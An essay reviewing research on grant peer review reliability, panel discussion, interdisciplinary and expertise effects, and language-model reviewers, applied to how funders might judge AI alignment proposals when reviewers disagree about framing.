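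In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) using a copy of the agency's procedure. They found no agreement among the reviewers (the intraclass correlation was 0), and the outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the research.

However, all 25 applications had won funding, either at once or after revision, so the pool contained few weak ones. Excluding weak applications reduces the variance between proposals but not the disagreement about each one. Across the full range of NIH applications, a single reviewer's reliability is about 0.34, but it falls to roughly zero among the better-scoring two thirds. The 25-application study is therefore good evidence that reviewers struggle to rank strong applications, but only weak evidence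 that they can't recognise poor ones. Similarly, in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on the funding decision for 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top ones, and greater expertise made no difference.

*How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019) has the same limitation, since all 48 applications it used had eventually won funding, but it had about 26 reviewers for each. It estimates that three reviewers together reach a reliability of only 0.2 on overall impact, and that it would take twelve to reach 0.5.

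The largest of these studies, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), gives higher figures. It collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders, analysed about two thirds of them, and estimated that a funder would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75. Papers at machine-learning conferences do a little better, according to ICLR 2025 figures in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026).

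| Study | What reviewers scored | Reliability of one reviewer | Reliability of the usual average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jerrim and de Vries | 4,144 UK social science proposals | 0.17 | about 0.43 |
| Pier and colleagues (2018) | 25 NIH applications, all eventually funded | 0 | 0 |
| Forscher and colleagues | 48 NIH applications, all eventually funded | about 0.08 | 0.2 |
| Hesselberg and colleagues | 24,690 applications to four Norwegian funders | 0.18–0.29 | 0.50–0.65 |
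| Huang and Zhou | 8,655 papers at ICLR 2025 | 0.33 | 0.66 |

(The 0.43 and the 0.08 follow from the averaging formula.)

Reliability can be low even when reviewers give similar scores. At the Foundation Dam, one of the Norwegian funders, reviewers differed from the average score by only 0.54 points on a seven-point scale, the smallest gap of the four. It also had the lowest reliability, because its applications all received similar scores. A narrow range of scores may also explain why Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework*, found very high agreement among reviewers of European fellowships and training networks. They suggest that the proposals' generally high quality was partly responsible, and the gaps between scores are bound to be small when nearly everyone gives high scores.

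### From scores to decisions

Funders care most about whether different reviewers would have changed the decision. Graves, Barnett and Clarke (2011), in *Funding Grant Proposals for Scientific Research*, studied 2,705 proposals to Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council. They repeatedly resampled the panel members' scores to simulate panels with different members. Only 9% of the proposals won funding every time, 61% never did, and 29% won or lost depending on who was on the panel.

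Cortes and Lawrence tested how consistent reviewing was at the 2014 NeurIPS conference by sending about a tenth of the submitted papers to two separate committees. They report that the committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the experiment, and that each committee accepted only about half of the papers the other accepted. Two committees choosing at random would have shared about 24% of their acceptances. Because the sample is small, Cortes and Lawrence put the true overlap between the real committees at roughly 38% to 64%.

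Cortes and Lawrence's model of the scores attributed about half of the variation to personal opinion. When they simulated a conference with that much subjectivity and three reviewers per paper, about 62% of acceptances survived a second review. The simulation may have overstated how often committees agree. The two actual committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence compare this with a predicted 0.50, but their model predicts 0.50 for single reviews and about 0.75 for averages of three. One possible reason for the shortfall is that members of a committee influenced one another, so they agreed more among themselves than they would have with outsiders.

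### Is it noise or a different reading of the criteria?

Hesselberg and colleagues divide disagreement into three kinds, following the book *Noise* by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein. Level noise comes from reviewers who are strict or lenient with everyone. Pattern noise comes from how an individual reviewer reacts to particular proposals, and occasion noise from day-to-day changes in the same reviewer. Removing level noise at the Norwegian funders would have reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%.

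This leaves pattern noise and occasion noise, which the Norwegian data can't separate. An alignment reviewer who marks down every theoretical proposal adds to pattern noise by this definition, even if the low marks reflect a settled and well-argued opinion. Any framing disagreement would therefore count as noise in a study of this kind.

In *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review* (2012), the philosopher of science Carole Lee objects to treating all such variation as error. Lee builds on Thomas Kuhn's point that scientists can share criteria and still reasonably differ over how to interpret and apply them. Reviewers of a proposal may all look for significance, soundness and novelty, but each first has to decide in what respect the work should be significant, sound or new. Framing disagreement is one example, since alignment reviewers who fear different failures will look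 for different kinds of significance.

Several findings fit this account. Forscher and colleagues found that reviewers agreed most about the investigator, whose publications and past grants they could count. They agreed much less about significance, and a funder would need around 20 reviewers to reach a reliability of 0.5. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) quotes the NIH researchers, who were surprised that reviewers were "internally consistent" but differed in how they turned a number of weaknesses into a score. The Norwegian reviewers chosen for their expertise in an applicant's subject disagreed about 15% more than the others, although Hesselberg and colleagues had expected them to disagree less.

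None of this proves that the differences are legitimate. Significance may be harder to guess, and experts may have received the most difficult applications. Lee argues only that nobody knows how much of the disagreement is reasonable until someone does the research. She also accepts that disagreement can make the outcome arbitrary, since it depends on whose perspective the funder happened to invite. This is just as bad for a rejected applicant when the reviewers had good reasons to disagree.

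More agreement would not necessarily improve decisions. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly by accepting the papers with the most references. They add that if errors are unavoidable, it may be better for reviewers to make different ones, so that the same kind of paper isn't rejected every time. This applies to a small field like alignment, where a few funders with the same blind spot could leave a whole line of work unfunded.

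Reviewers seem to disagree less when they have experience with a particular scheme. *Does reviewing experience reduce disagreement in proposals evaluation?* (Seeber, Vlegels and colleagues, 2021) studied 52,488 proposals to the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie programme and 1,939 to another European programme, COST. Reviewers who had worked on earlier calls of the same scheme gave scores closer to the average for each proposal. Experience of reviewing for other schemes had no effect, which suggests that reviewers were learning what that scheme's funder wanted.

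Seeber and colleagues think this removes unwarranted disagreement, and they assume that the average score is roughly correct. But a reviewer can also get closer to the average by learning what colleagues tend to like. If an alignment funder's first reviewers all feared the same kind of failure, later recruits might learn to score accordingly, and the scores would show the same improvement in agreement.

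A funder could find out how much of the disagreement lasts by asking reviewers to score the same proposals twice, some weeks apart. Suppose a single reviewer's reliability is 0.2, so that 80% of the variation in scores comes from something other than quality that reviewers agree on. If reviewers' first and second scores correlate at 0.9, 10% of the variation is passing noise and the other 70% reflects lasting differences between reviewers. If they correlate at 0.3, 70% is passing noise and 10% reflects lasting differences. The gap would have to be long enough for reviewers to forget their first scores, because remembering them would make the noise look smaller than it is.

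Lasting differences between reviewers would still include leniency and expertise. To isolate the effect of framing, the funder would also have to record each reviewer's view of the alignment problem in advance, then collect separate scores for importance and chance of success on several proposals from each framing. If framing is responsible, how far a reviewer's scores fall above or below the average should depend on the proposal's framing, mainly for importance. None of the grant studies described here did this.

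### What discussion changes

Many funders hope that a panel meeting will resolve the disagreements that remain after independent scoring. *Disagreements in peer review*, an essay prompted by Lee's argument, recommends discussion for a good reason. Averaging the scores early discards the reviewers' explanations, while discussion lets reviewers explore why they differ.

*Your comments are meaner than your score* (2017) tested what happens in practice, a year before Pier's research group published the study that found no agreement. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues recruited 42 experienced NIH reviewers and divided them into four panels, which drew on the same pool of 25 cancer research applications with the applicants' names disguised. For each application, three assigned reviewers gave preliminary scores from 1 (best) to 9. Each panel then discussed the half that had scored best, the assigned reviewers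 announced their final scores, and everyone on the panel voted.

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

| | Preliminary scores of assigned reviewers | Final scores of assigned reviewers | Final scores of the whole panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement within a panel | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Agreement between panels | 0.23 | 0.10 | −0.05 |

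During discussion, members of each panel came to agree with one another, but the panels' scores moved apart. The application given the pseudonym "Molloy" shows how this can happen. In two of the panels, its assigned reviewers began with the same average score of 3, where lower is better. When the three reviewers in one panel announced final scores of 4, the chair remarked that 4 was a very good score given the serious concerns they had raised. One reviewer changed to a 5, and the other two followed. That panel's final score was 50 on a scale from 10 to 90, while the other panel's was 30.

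Only twelve applications were discussed by two or more panels, and the growth in the gap between panels narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. But an earlier Finnish experiment had a similar result. According to Pier and colleagues, Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels that assessed the same 65 health research applications, and discussion did not make the scores more reliable.

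A funder with a single panel would see only the growing agreement. Hesselberg and colleagues warn that such agreement can come from deference to a senior member or from anchoring on the first score mentioned. A panel could therefore appear to have resolved a dispute about framing when it had adopted the view of whoever spoke first or with the most authority.

Discussion does not always change scores much. Carpenter, Sullivan and colleagues (2015) found that, in reviews of 260 biomedical applications, assigned reviewers mostly stayed close to their initial scores. When scores did move, they tended to move towards the less favourable ones.

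In *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2022) tested how reviewers respond to each other's scores in two real grant competitions at a university. They showed 369 evaluators scores that supposedly came from other reviewers, and randomly varied whether these were higher or lower than the evaluator's own. Evaluators who saw lower scores reduced their own by more than those who saw higher scores raised theirs. Their written reasons suggest that this was because evaluators looked for weaknesses after seeing lower scores, but more often said they trusted their own judgement after seeing higher ones.

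A single bad review also seems to greatly reduce a proposal's chances at the UK council. Jerrim and de Vries found that 56% of proposals with four strong reviews won funding, compared with 22% of those with three strong reviews and one weak one. Some of the proposals with a weak review must really have been worse, so they also compared proposals that all had two strong independent reviews. Of these, 54% won funding when the third review came from an enthusiastic nominee, and 27% when it came from an unimpressed independent reviewer. This comparison is imperfect because a well-connected applicant may find it easier to get a nominee to respond. But if it is roughly right, one reviewer who rejects a proposal's framing could halve its chances even when the other reviewers admire it.

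Scores can also rise after discussion. Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025), in *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, followed more than 70,000 reviews through the 2024 and 2025 conferences, where authors could reply to their reviewers. Between 75% and 81% of scores stayed the same, only about 1% fell, and the rest rose. Disagreement between reviewers shrank by 9–10%. A reviewer's initial score and the other reviewers' scores were among the best predictors of whether a score would change, but replies that offered evidence also helped. The study had no control group of reviewers who couldn't see the other scores, so it can't show how much of the convergence was due to persuasion. Unlike the people in Lane's experiment, these reviewers also heard from the authors, who had a strong interest in defending their work.

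### When the two sides disagree about AI risk

Most of these reviewers came from the same discipline and argued for only minutes. The closest test of framing disagreement gave people with opposing views of AI far longer to argue. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The 22 participants comprised a concerned group of experts on AI and its risks and a sceptical group made up mainly of superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events.

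By the end, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither side had moved much towards the other. They also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might change people's minds. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found was expected to close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point.

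The sides were much closer about the distant future. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that AI would have severe negative effects on humanity, such as extinction or a major fall in population, within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. So they seem to have disagreed more about how soon and how suddenly AI could go badly wrong than about whether it could.

Views that survive this much argument are not passing noise. In 2016, most of Open Philanthropy's advisors likewise remained sceptical of MIRI's agenda after a full day of discussion. But the collaboration had few participants, the organisers chose them because they disagreed, and they forecast catastrophes instead of scoring proposals. Someone who puts the risk at 0.12% might still support a cheap study of how to detect deception in language models, because it would be useful for other reasons. The collaboration's results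 suggest that a panel meeting won't make reviewers share a framing, but they don't show how often reviewers could agree on a grant anyway.

### Language models as reviewers

Conferences have started to use language models in review, partly because submissions have outgrown the supply of reviewers. AAAI, a large conference, added an AI review to every main-track submission in 2026. A model is attractive to a funder because it can score every proposal as many times as the funder wants.

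Huang and Zhou compared five ways of getting scores from a model. One was simply to ask GPT-4o-mini to rate each abstract. On 232 ICLR 2025 papers chosen to cover the whole range of quality, these ratings had a correlation of 0.42 with the average human score. The correlation fell to 0.20 on all 11,513 scored submissions, most of which were of middling quality. A single human reviewer's scores had a correlation of about 0.45 with the average of the other reviewers' scores. GPT-4o-mini was old and small by 2026, and it saw only the title and abstract, so current models reading whole papers may well do better.

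The model's scores were also far too high. On the full set, it gave a failing score to only 0.5% of the papers that human reviewers had placed below the acceptance threshold. Moving the threshold corrected much of this, which shows that the model could rank papers to some extent even though nearly all of its scores fell within a narrow range.

Huang and Zhou also had the same model rate the same papers three times, a test that is awkward to run with people. The model's reliability was 0.42, which means that a good deal of the variation in single ratings was noise within a single reviewer.

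AI reviewers can have the opposite problem and agree with one another too much. Huang and Zhou cite Baumann and colleagues (2026), who found this in 75,800 reviews of 19,490 submissions to ICLR 2026. In a sample of 60 papers, automated rewrites that mostly changed the style and added no experiments also raised the scores. A funder that replaced four human reviewers with four similar models might see much less variance in scores and conclude that its proposals were uncontroversial, without learning that people who think differently about alignment disagree about them.

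Neither study compared reviewers with rival framings. Huang and Zhou varied the model, the text it read and the way it gave its scores, and they judged the results against average human scores and citations. An average across opposed framings is a poor target for this purpose, because a model could match it perfectly without representing either side's view. A better test would be to have a model review the same alignment proposals from several framings, and then ask researchers who hold each framing whether they recognise the scores and reasons as their own.

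## How do panels treat proposals from outside their own discipline?

Reviewing interdisciplinary proposals is the closest well-studied parallel to reviewing alignment proposals when reviewers disagree about what the problem is. Like alignment reviewers, an economist and a historian reading the same proposal may differ over what makes a good question, which methods to trust and what would count as a result. The economist may want a hypothesis that data could refute, while the historian wants a close reading of one archive.

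An economist seldom thinks that history is pointless. She can accept that historians have their own aims and ask only whether a proposal is good history. But a reviewer who believes that agent foundations can't make AI safer rejects its aim, at least as alignment research. Studies of multidisciplinary panels may therefore understate how much alignment reviewers can disagree.

### The penalty for combining fields

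The Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme funds basic research in all disciplines through one annual competition. Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, analysed all 18,476 proposals it received over five years. Applicants choose from 1,238 field codes and give each code they choose a percentage. The codes form a tree, with related fields on the same branch.

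To measure how far a proposal spans different fields, Bromham and colleagues borrowed a formula that ecologists use for biodiversity. For a proposal in two fields, it reduces to:

interdisciplinary distance = 4 × share of first field × share of second field × distance between the fields

The distance between fields runs from 0 to 1. An even split between computer science and philosophy, which are on separate main branches, scores 1. A 90/10 split between them scores 0.36, and an even split between two fields half as far apart scores 0.5.

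The estimated chance of winning a grant fell from 20.5% for a proposal in a single field to 14.7% for one with the maximum distance between its fields. The penalty remained when Bromham and colleagues controlled for the main field, the number of investigators and the type of university. It also appeared in nearly every field. Averaging the success rates of the combined fields would not explain this, because proposals from less successful fields should then have gained from being combined with more successful ones.

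Bromham and colleagues could not tell whether interdisciplinary proposals deserved their lower funding rate. Reviewers may lack the knowledge to judge every part of a broad proposal, but broad proposals may also be less focused, and collaboration across fields takes time. Bammer, in *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded*, suspects the reviewers are at fault, arguing that specialists in one discipline may be poor judges of how a project plans to combine several.

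Banal-Estañol, Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo (2019) found a similar penalty for diverse teams at the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council. Teams whose members differed more in skills, education or scientific ability were less likely to win funding, but generally more likely to succeed if funded. This could happen if reviewers held diverse teams to a higher standard, or if diverse teams' proposals varied more in quality, so that the few that were funded were especially good.

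In alignment, this kind of penalty would apply to projects such as the audit of police facial recognition, which combines computer science with interviews and law. It would not explain low marks for the FairBot proposal, because an applicant could classify that proposal entirely as mathematical logic, giving it a distance of 0. For that proposal, the distance that matters is between the reviewer and the topic.

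### Reviewers who are close to the topic

Funders usually choose reviewers who know a proposal's topic, which makes it hard to tell whether these reviewers score differently or just receive different proposals. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) avoided this problem by assigning reviewers at random in a real competition at a US medical school for short proposals on endocrine (hormone-related) disease. Each of 142 researchers scored 15 of the 150 proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact, without knowing who had written them or who else was reviewing. About two thirds of the researchers had never published on these diseases. Boudreau and colleagues measured how close each proposal was to a reviewer's own work by comparing the standard keywords for the proposal with those for the reviewer's papers.

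Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own work. Boudreau (2026) puts the gap between the closest and most distant reviewers at 0.86 points in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, a later review of experiments on peer review. That is about half the standard deviation of scores after adjusting for proposal quality and reviewer leniency. Counting only the closest reviewers' scores would have moved proposals by more than 30 places in the ranking on average.

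Boudreau and colleagues think specialists score proposals lower than distant reviewers do because they notice more flaws. Non-specialists can see the appeal of a new treatment but not why the experiment might fail. If distant reviewers were merely less well informed, their scores should have been more scattered but no higher on average. A funder that averages the scores could therefore rank a proposal below an equally good one just because its reviewers knew the field better.

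Boudreau and colleagues also measured each proposal's novelty, as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the biomedical literature. Scores rose with modest novelty but fell for the most novel proposals, regardless of how close reviewers were to the topic. Boudreau cautions that nobody can change a proposal's novelty without changing anything else about it, so the lower scores don't prove that reviewers were biased, and the most novel ideas may have been less promising.

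Other studies have found that reviewers favour work like their own. Seeber and colleagues cite Tamblyn and colleagues (2018), who found that reviewers give lower scores to applicants from a different scientific domain. Boudreau and colleagues cite Li (2015), who found that NIH committees favoured research close to their members' own. Those committees knew who the applicants were and discussed the proposals together, so members had more chance to argue for their own area. Specialists may be harsher because they know the field well but kinder because they are loyal to it, and the overall effect may depend on the setting.

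Alignment reviewers who understand a proposal's methods don't always agree with its view of the problem. A logician may fully understand the FairBot proof and think it has nothing to do with safe AI, while a policy researcher who can't follow the proof may find its purpose compelling. The medical reviewers, by contrast, all had reason to want better treatments for endocrine disease. Their scores are some evidence that a logician might judge the applicant's method sternly, but little evidence of how a reviewer with a rival framing would judge the work's purpose.

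### How panellists settle different standards

Panels in the social sciences and humanities have long had to deal with rival standards. The sociologist Michèle Lamont studied several such panels for her book *How Professors Think*. She called their world "a somewhat secretive world" when she spoke to Berkowitz (2009) for *Peering behind the curtain of peer review*. *Fairness as Appropriateness* (Mallard, Lamont and Guetzkow, 2009) analyses 81 interviews with panellists from five multidisciplinary fellowship competitions.

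Mallard and colleagues identified four styles of argument about what makes research good. Panellists using a positivist style wanted testable hypotheses and general findings. Those using a comprehensive style wanted detailed understanding of a particular case in its context. Those using a constructivist style favoured attention to the researcher's standpoint and to people whom scholars had overlooked, and those using a utilitarian style favoured practical usefulness.

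The panellists thought fairness required reviewers to judge each proposal in the style that suited its own field, which Mallard and colleagues call cognitive contextualization. On this view, an economist who would demand a testable hypothesis from another economist should not mark down an anthropologist for lacking one. Earlier writers on fairness had instead recommended that reviewers translate their personal standards into general criteria and apply those to everyone.

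Lamont also found that panellists deferred to whoever knew the proposal's field best, and expected the same deference when their own field came up. This saves time and avoids conflict. But Lamont and Katri Huutoniemi, who later compared American and Finnish panels, argued that panellists with overlapping expertise are more willing to challenge one another.

Panels that work this way have difficulty with interdisciplinary proposals, which may not belong to any one member's field. Seeber and colleagues cite Grit Laudel's point that a single reviewer may be unable to assess every part of a proposal. Lamont wrote in *A Fairness Doctrine For Academia* (HuffPost) that panellists have no agreed standards for interdisciplinary work, so they use those of existing disciplines. A proposal in two fields may then have to satisfy two specialists separately. If each would approve 40% of proposals, and their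 judgements were unrelated, only 16% would satisfy both. Having to satisfy both could explain some of the Australian penalty, although Bromham and colleagues had no data on what reviewers said.

Funders usually ask panels to treat proposals equally. The European Science Foundation's principles for reviewers, for example, require panels to assess applications "on similar grounds within the same funding programme" (ESF 2025). A panel can do this and still defer to other disciplines by judging each proposal by the standards of its own field. This works as long as the panellists agree that every field deserves some of the money.

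### Do specialists judge better?

Deferring to specialists makes sense if they are better at picking out good research. Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (2024), in *Expert Predictions and Errors in Research Funding Decisions*, tested this with 16,636 scores that 75 panellists gave to applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish funder, between 2012 and 2018. They used a language model to compare each panellist's publications with the text of each application, and counted the closest quarter of matches as expert reviews. They followed the funded projects for at least five years.

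Only experts' scores usefully predicted outcomes. Projects that an expert scored one standard deviation worse went on to produce 20% fewer publications and 62% fewer citations. Reviewers who had published in prestigious journals had more influence over funding decisions, but their scores predicted results no better unless they also knew the topic.

Franzoni and colleagues found that the experts still made large errors, mostly by being too optimistic about proposals they scored well, although their bad scores were accurate. The researchers suggest that experts may overestimate, perhaps in good faith, what their own area can deliver. This is compatible with the medical school experiment, since specialists can be harsher than outsiders on average and still overrate the proposals they like.

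The study has weaknesses as a guide to deference. Outcomes exist only for funded projects, which Franzoni and colleagues had to correct for statistically. Applications were not randomly assigned to experts and non-experts, so experts may have handled topics that were easier to predict. Franzoni and Stanaj (2026) also point out in *Causal impact of content expertise on predictions of biomedical research outcomes* that forecasting research generally finds little or no advantage from knowing the topic. To test whether expertise improves predictions, they began a trial that randomly gives biomedical reviewers a proposal either close to their own work or further from it. The reviewers predict results such as citations and press coverage. The registered plan, *Causal Impact of Content-Aligned Expertise on Grant Peer-Review Predictive Performance* (Franzoni, 2025), required at least 490 predictions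 and included a comparison of groups of non-experts with the best and worst individual experts.

Even if experts were clearly better at predicting citations, alignment funders still wouldn't know whether experts were better at picking work that makes AI safer. Citations show whether other researchers found the work useful, and a framing with many adherents produces many citations.

### Hidden weights

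A reviewer's background can also affect how much weight they give each criterion. The Swiss National Science Foundation, for example, asks reviewers to mark the applicant's track record, the project's scientific relevance, and its methods and feasibility separately, and to give an overall assessment (Würth, Milzow and Egger, in *Influence of Evaluation Criteria on Overall Assessment in Peer Review*). Reviewers decide for themselves how to combine the three marks. Researchers can estimate these unstated weights by comparing many overall assessments with the separate marks.

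In 2,105 review reports for the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research, which emphasises strategic relevance, reviewers gave research quality twice the weight of relevance and four times the weight of the applicant's qualifications. Suppose an alignment proposal gets 9 out of 10 for quality, 3 for relevance and 6 for the applicant. It would score 6.9 overall with the Swedish reviewers' weights of 4, 2 and 1, but 5.1 if the weights for quality and relevance were swapped. If proposals needed a 6 to be funded, two reviewers could agree on every mark and still disagree about whether to fund this one.

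Swedish reviewers who knew less about a proposal's topic fell back more on the applicant's qualifications. If alignment reviewers do the same, a reviewer who can't follow the arguments in an unfamiliar framing may score the applicant's CV instead of the proposal. That would hurt new researchers most, especially in areas such as agent foundations, where good work may not lead to the usual publications and posts.

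A funder could reduce this problem by fixing the weights in advance and calculating the overall score itself, but it would lose anything a reviewer noticed that didn't fit the criteria. It could instead look for hidden weights in the written reviews. Kolarz and Machado (2025) used generative AI to do this in *Inside the Funding Process*, which studied the criteria reviewers prioritised in the Austrian Science Fund's Emerging Fields programme.

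### Who compares the framings?

If an alignment panel fully adopted the custom of deference, reviewers would judge only proposals from their own field. Agent foundations researchers would judge agent foundations proposals, for example, and interpretability researchers would judge interpretability proposals. Nobody would reject a proposal for framing the problem the wrong way. But each group would score proposals by its own standard, and the funder would still have to divide the money among the fields, as it would with separate reviewer pools.

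The groups might also differ in strictness. Lee and Schunn compared 423 reviews of philosophy and psychology papers submitted to a single conference, and Seeber and colleagues cite their work as evidence that strictness varies between disciplines. For example, specialists in framing X might give half their proposals at least 8 out of 10, while specialists in framing Y give only a sixth of theirs that much, even though the two sets of proposals are equally good.

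| Rule for funding | Grants to X | Grants to Y |
|---|---|---|
| Every proposal with 8 or more (12 proposals from each framing) | 6 | 2 |
| The best third of each framing (12 from each) | 4 | 4 |
| The best third of each framing (24 from X, 12 from Y) | 8 | 4 |

Using the same score cutoff for all proposals favors framings whose specialists score more generously. Funding the best third of proposals from each framing removes that advantage but gives more grants to whichever framing submits more proposals. Either rule divides the money between the framings without anyone asking which kind of research would do more for safety.

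Specialists can't tell whether their framing is right just by knowing it well. The best available approach is to defer to them only on questions they can answer without assuming that it is, such as whether the argument is sound, whether the applicant can do the work, and how much success would help if the obstacle the proposal addresses is real. Reviewers from several framings would then separately estimate how likely the obstacle is to be real and important, and give their reasons. The funder would have to decide how to weigh those estimates.

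For example, a specialist might give the FairBot applicant a 40% chance of finding a useful bound. Four reviewers with different framings might put the chance that such a bound would matter for safety at 50%, 30%, 5% and 1%. Multiplying each by 40% gives a 20%, 12%, 2% or 0.4% chance that the project produces a bound that matters for safety. This fiftyfold range comes entirely from the reviewers' disagreement about safety, which would be hidden if one reviewer assessed the whole proposal.

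Open Philanthropy divided the questions in a similar way in 2016, but its advisors weren't always sure which obstacle MIRI had in mind. Applicants would therefore need to state the obstacle and explain, step by step, how their result would help overcome it. A reviewer who shares the applicant's framing could check that the statement is fair before the other reviewers see it.

When panels defer to specialists on soundness, a framing's supporters also end up checking one another's work. If the Danish results hold for alignment, specialists' doubts about a method deserve more trust than their enthusiasm. A funder could add a reviewer who knows the methods but has no stake in the framing, such as a logician who doesn't work on AI. Open Philanthropy's external reviewers had roughly this role, although few people were qualified to judge MIRI's work.

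The final comparison still isn't neutral, because the funder's staff have their own views of what the problem is. They choose whom to ask about the obstacle, and they decide what to do when the answers are 50% and 1%. They can at least publish the estimates and the weights they used, so a rejected applicant can tell whether the specialists found a flaw in the work or the funder doubted it would matter.

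## Does reviewer disagreement predict later impact?

When reviewers' estimates of the chance that a result would matter range from 1% to 50%, a funder could treat the disagreement as a reason to reject the proposal or a reason to fund it. Many critics of peer review believe that work that divides reviewers is riskier, but more often exceptional, than work they all mildly like. If so, ranking proposals by their average score leaves out some of the best. Shrader (2023) describes a choice experiment in which biomedical researchers preferred to fund projects with more disagreement among reviewers. The experiment did not test how such projects turn out.

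The belief combines three claims: novel work causes disagreement, novel work produces more rare successes, and disagreement is therefore a sign of a rare success. Even if the first two are true, disagreement can be almost useless as a guide. Suppose a funder receives 1,000 proposals, of which 100 are novel. Half of the novel proposals divide the reviewers, compared with 30% of the others, and 5% of the novel proposals would lead to exceptional work, compared with 1% of the others. Reviewers would then be divided on 320 proposals, 50 of them novel, and about five of the 320 would be exceptional, or 1.6%. Among the other 680, about nine would be exceptional, or 1.3%. Although novelty makes exceptional work five times as likely in this example, disagreement barely raises the odds, because reviewers mostly disagree for other reasons.

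The example assumes that disagreement is informative only because it is a sign of novelty. It could also be informative for other reasons, for instance if a lone supporter has noticed something the others missed. Researchers therefore have to test directly whether disagreement predicts success.

### Does novel work divide reviewers?

Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, studied peer-review records from 49 journals in the life and physical sciences. They treated a paper as more novel if it cited journals that other authors rarely cite together. They measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the reviewers' first recommendations, counting a rejection as 0 and anything better as 1. Across *Cell* and 47 physical-science journals, disagreement was about the same at every level of novelty. They couldn't include *Cell Reports* in this test because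 its records lacked reviewers' recommendations.

A yes-or-no recommendation doesn't distinguish a lukewarm reviewer from an enthusiastic one. Journal reviewers also judge finished work. Teplitskiy and colleagues cite a model by Gross and Bergstrom in which unbiased reviewers favour surprising ideas in papers but not in proposals, because only papers have results that could persuade a sceptic. Novel proposals might therefore divide reviewers more than novel papers do. The novelty measure would also miss some kinds of novelty that matter in alignment. A FairBot paper that cited only the usual logic journals would count as conventional, however strange it seemed as safety research.

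*Peer review: Risk and risk tolerance* (Gallo and Schmaling, 2022) found that reviewers disagreed more about risky proposals. In the study, 605 experienced reviewers scored short summaries of imaginary biomedical proposals from 1 (best) to 9. Each reviewer scored one summary with no weaknesses and another with a risky method, an inexperienced investigator or both. The method was risky because a bad result in the first experiment would have made the later ones impossible. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review*, which appears to use the same reviewers, gives the spread of their overall scores.

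| Summary | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| No weaknesses | 1.95 | 0.93 |
| Inexperienced investigator | 2.78 | 1.00 |
| Risky method | 3.49 | 1.35 |
| Both | 4.03 | 1.35 |

Part of the increase may come from the scale itself, since scores that average 1.95 have little room to spread. More importantly, Gallo and Schmaling used "risk" to mean a weakness in the method or the investigator, and they described the proposals' novelty in the same words every time. Their reviewers disagreed about how heavily to penalise a flaw, which gives a funder no obvious reason to favour proposals with divided scores.

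Neither study varied how a proposal framed its problem. Framing could divide alignment reviewers even when the work is neither novel nor badly designed. For example, reviewers might disagree about a routine facial-recognition audit if one of them cares only about AI takeover.

### Does novel work produce more rare successes?

The evidence for this claim is better, though it depends on how long researchers wait before counting citations. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan found in *Bias against Novelty in Science* that citation counts varied more among novel papers than among others. Novel papers were also slow to gain recognition and less likely than others to be among the most cited over a short period. According to an article in Social Science Space, moderately novel papers became significantly more likely to be among the most cited only after at least nine years. Highly novel papers appeared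 in journals whose impact factor, a measure of average citations, was 18% lower than for comparable papers.

Teplitskiy and colleagues found less consistent results. Novel papers gained more citations than others in the first year, but fewer in the smaller set of papers with five years of data. The five-year result depended on which other factors the researchers controlled for, so it's weak evidence against a long-term advantage.

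If exceptional work takes nine years to stand out, a study that follows papers for two or three years could miss the successes that make novel work worth the risk. Most of the studies of disagreement have this problem.

### What funded grants can't show

*Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* (Barnett, Glisson and Gallo, 2018) was the first study to test whether disagreement predicts citations. It covered 227 funded biomedical applications out of 2,063 that the American Institute of Biological Sciences had reviewed between 1999 and 2006. A typical application had ten reviewers. Barnett and colleagues added up the citations to each project's publications and adjusted them for field and year. They tested whether citations rose with the standard deviation or range of the scores, after adjusting for the panel's mean score.

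Neither measure of disagreement was associated with citations. Barnett and colleagues also looked for signs that the disputed projects had more extreme results, with both more failures and more big successes, and found none. The panel's mean score did predict citations, and the best-scored projects received about twice the average.

However, a study of funded work can miss the proposals that matter most here. Suppose four reviewers score each proposal from 1 to 10, and the funding line is a mean of 7. The funder receives 20 proposals with each of these patterns of scores:

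| Pattern | Scores | Panel mean | Score variance | Funded? | Would be exceptional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One supporter | 10, 4, 4, 4 | 5.5 | 6.75 | No | 4 of 20 |
| One critic | 9, 9, 9, 3 | 7.5 | 6.75 | Yes | 1 of 20 |
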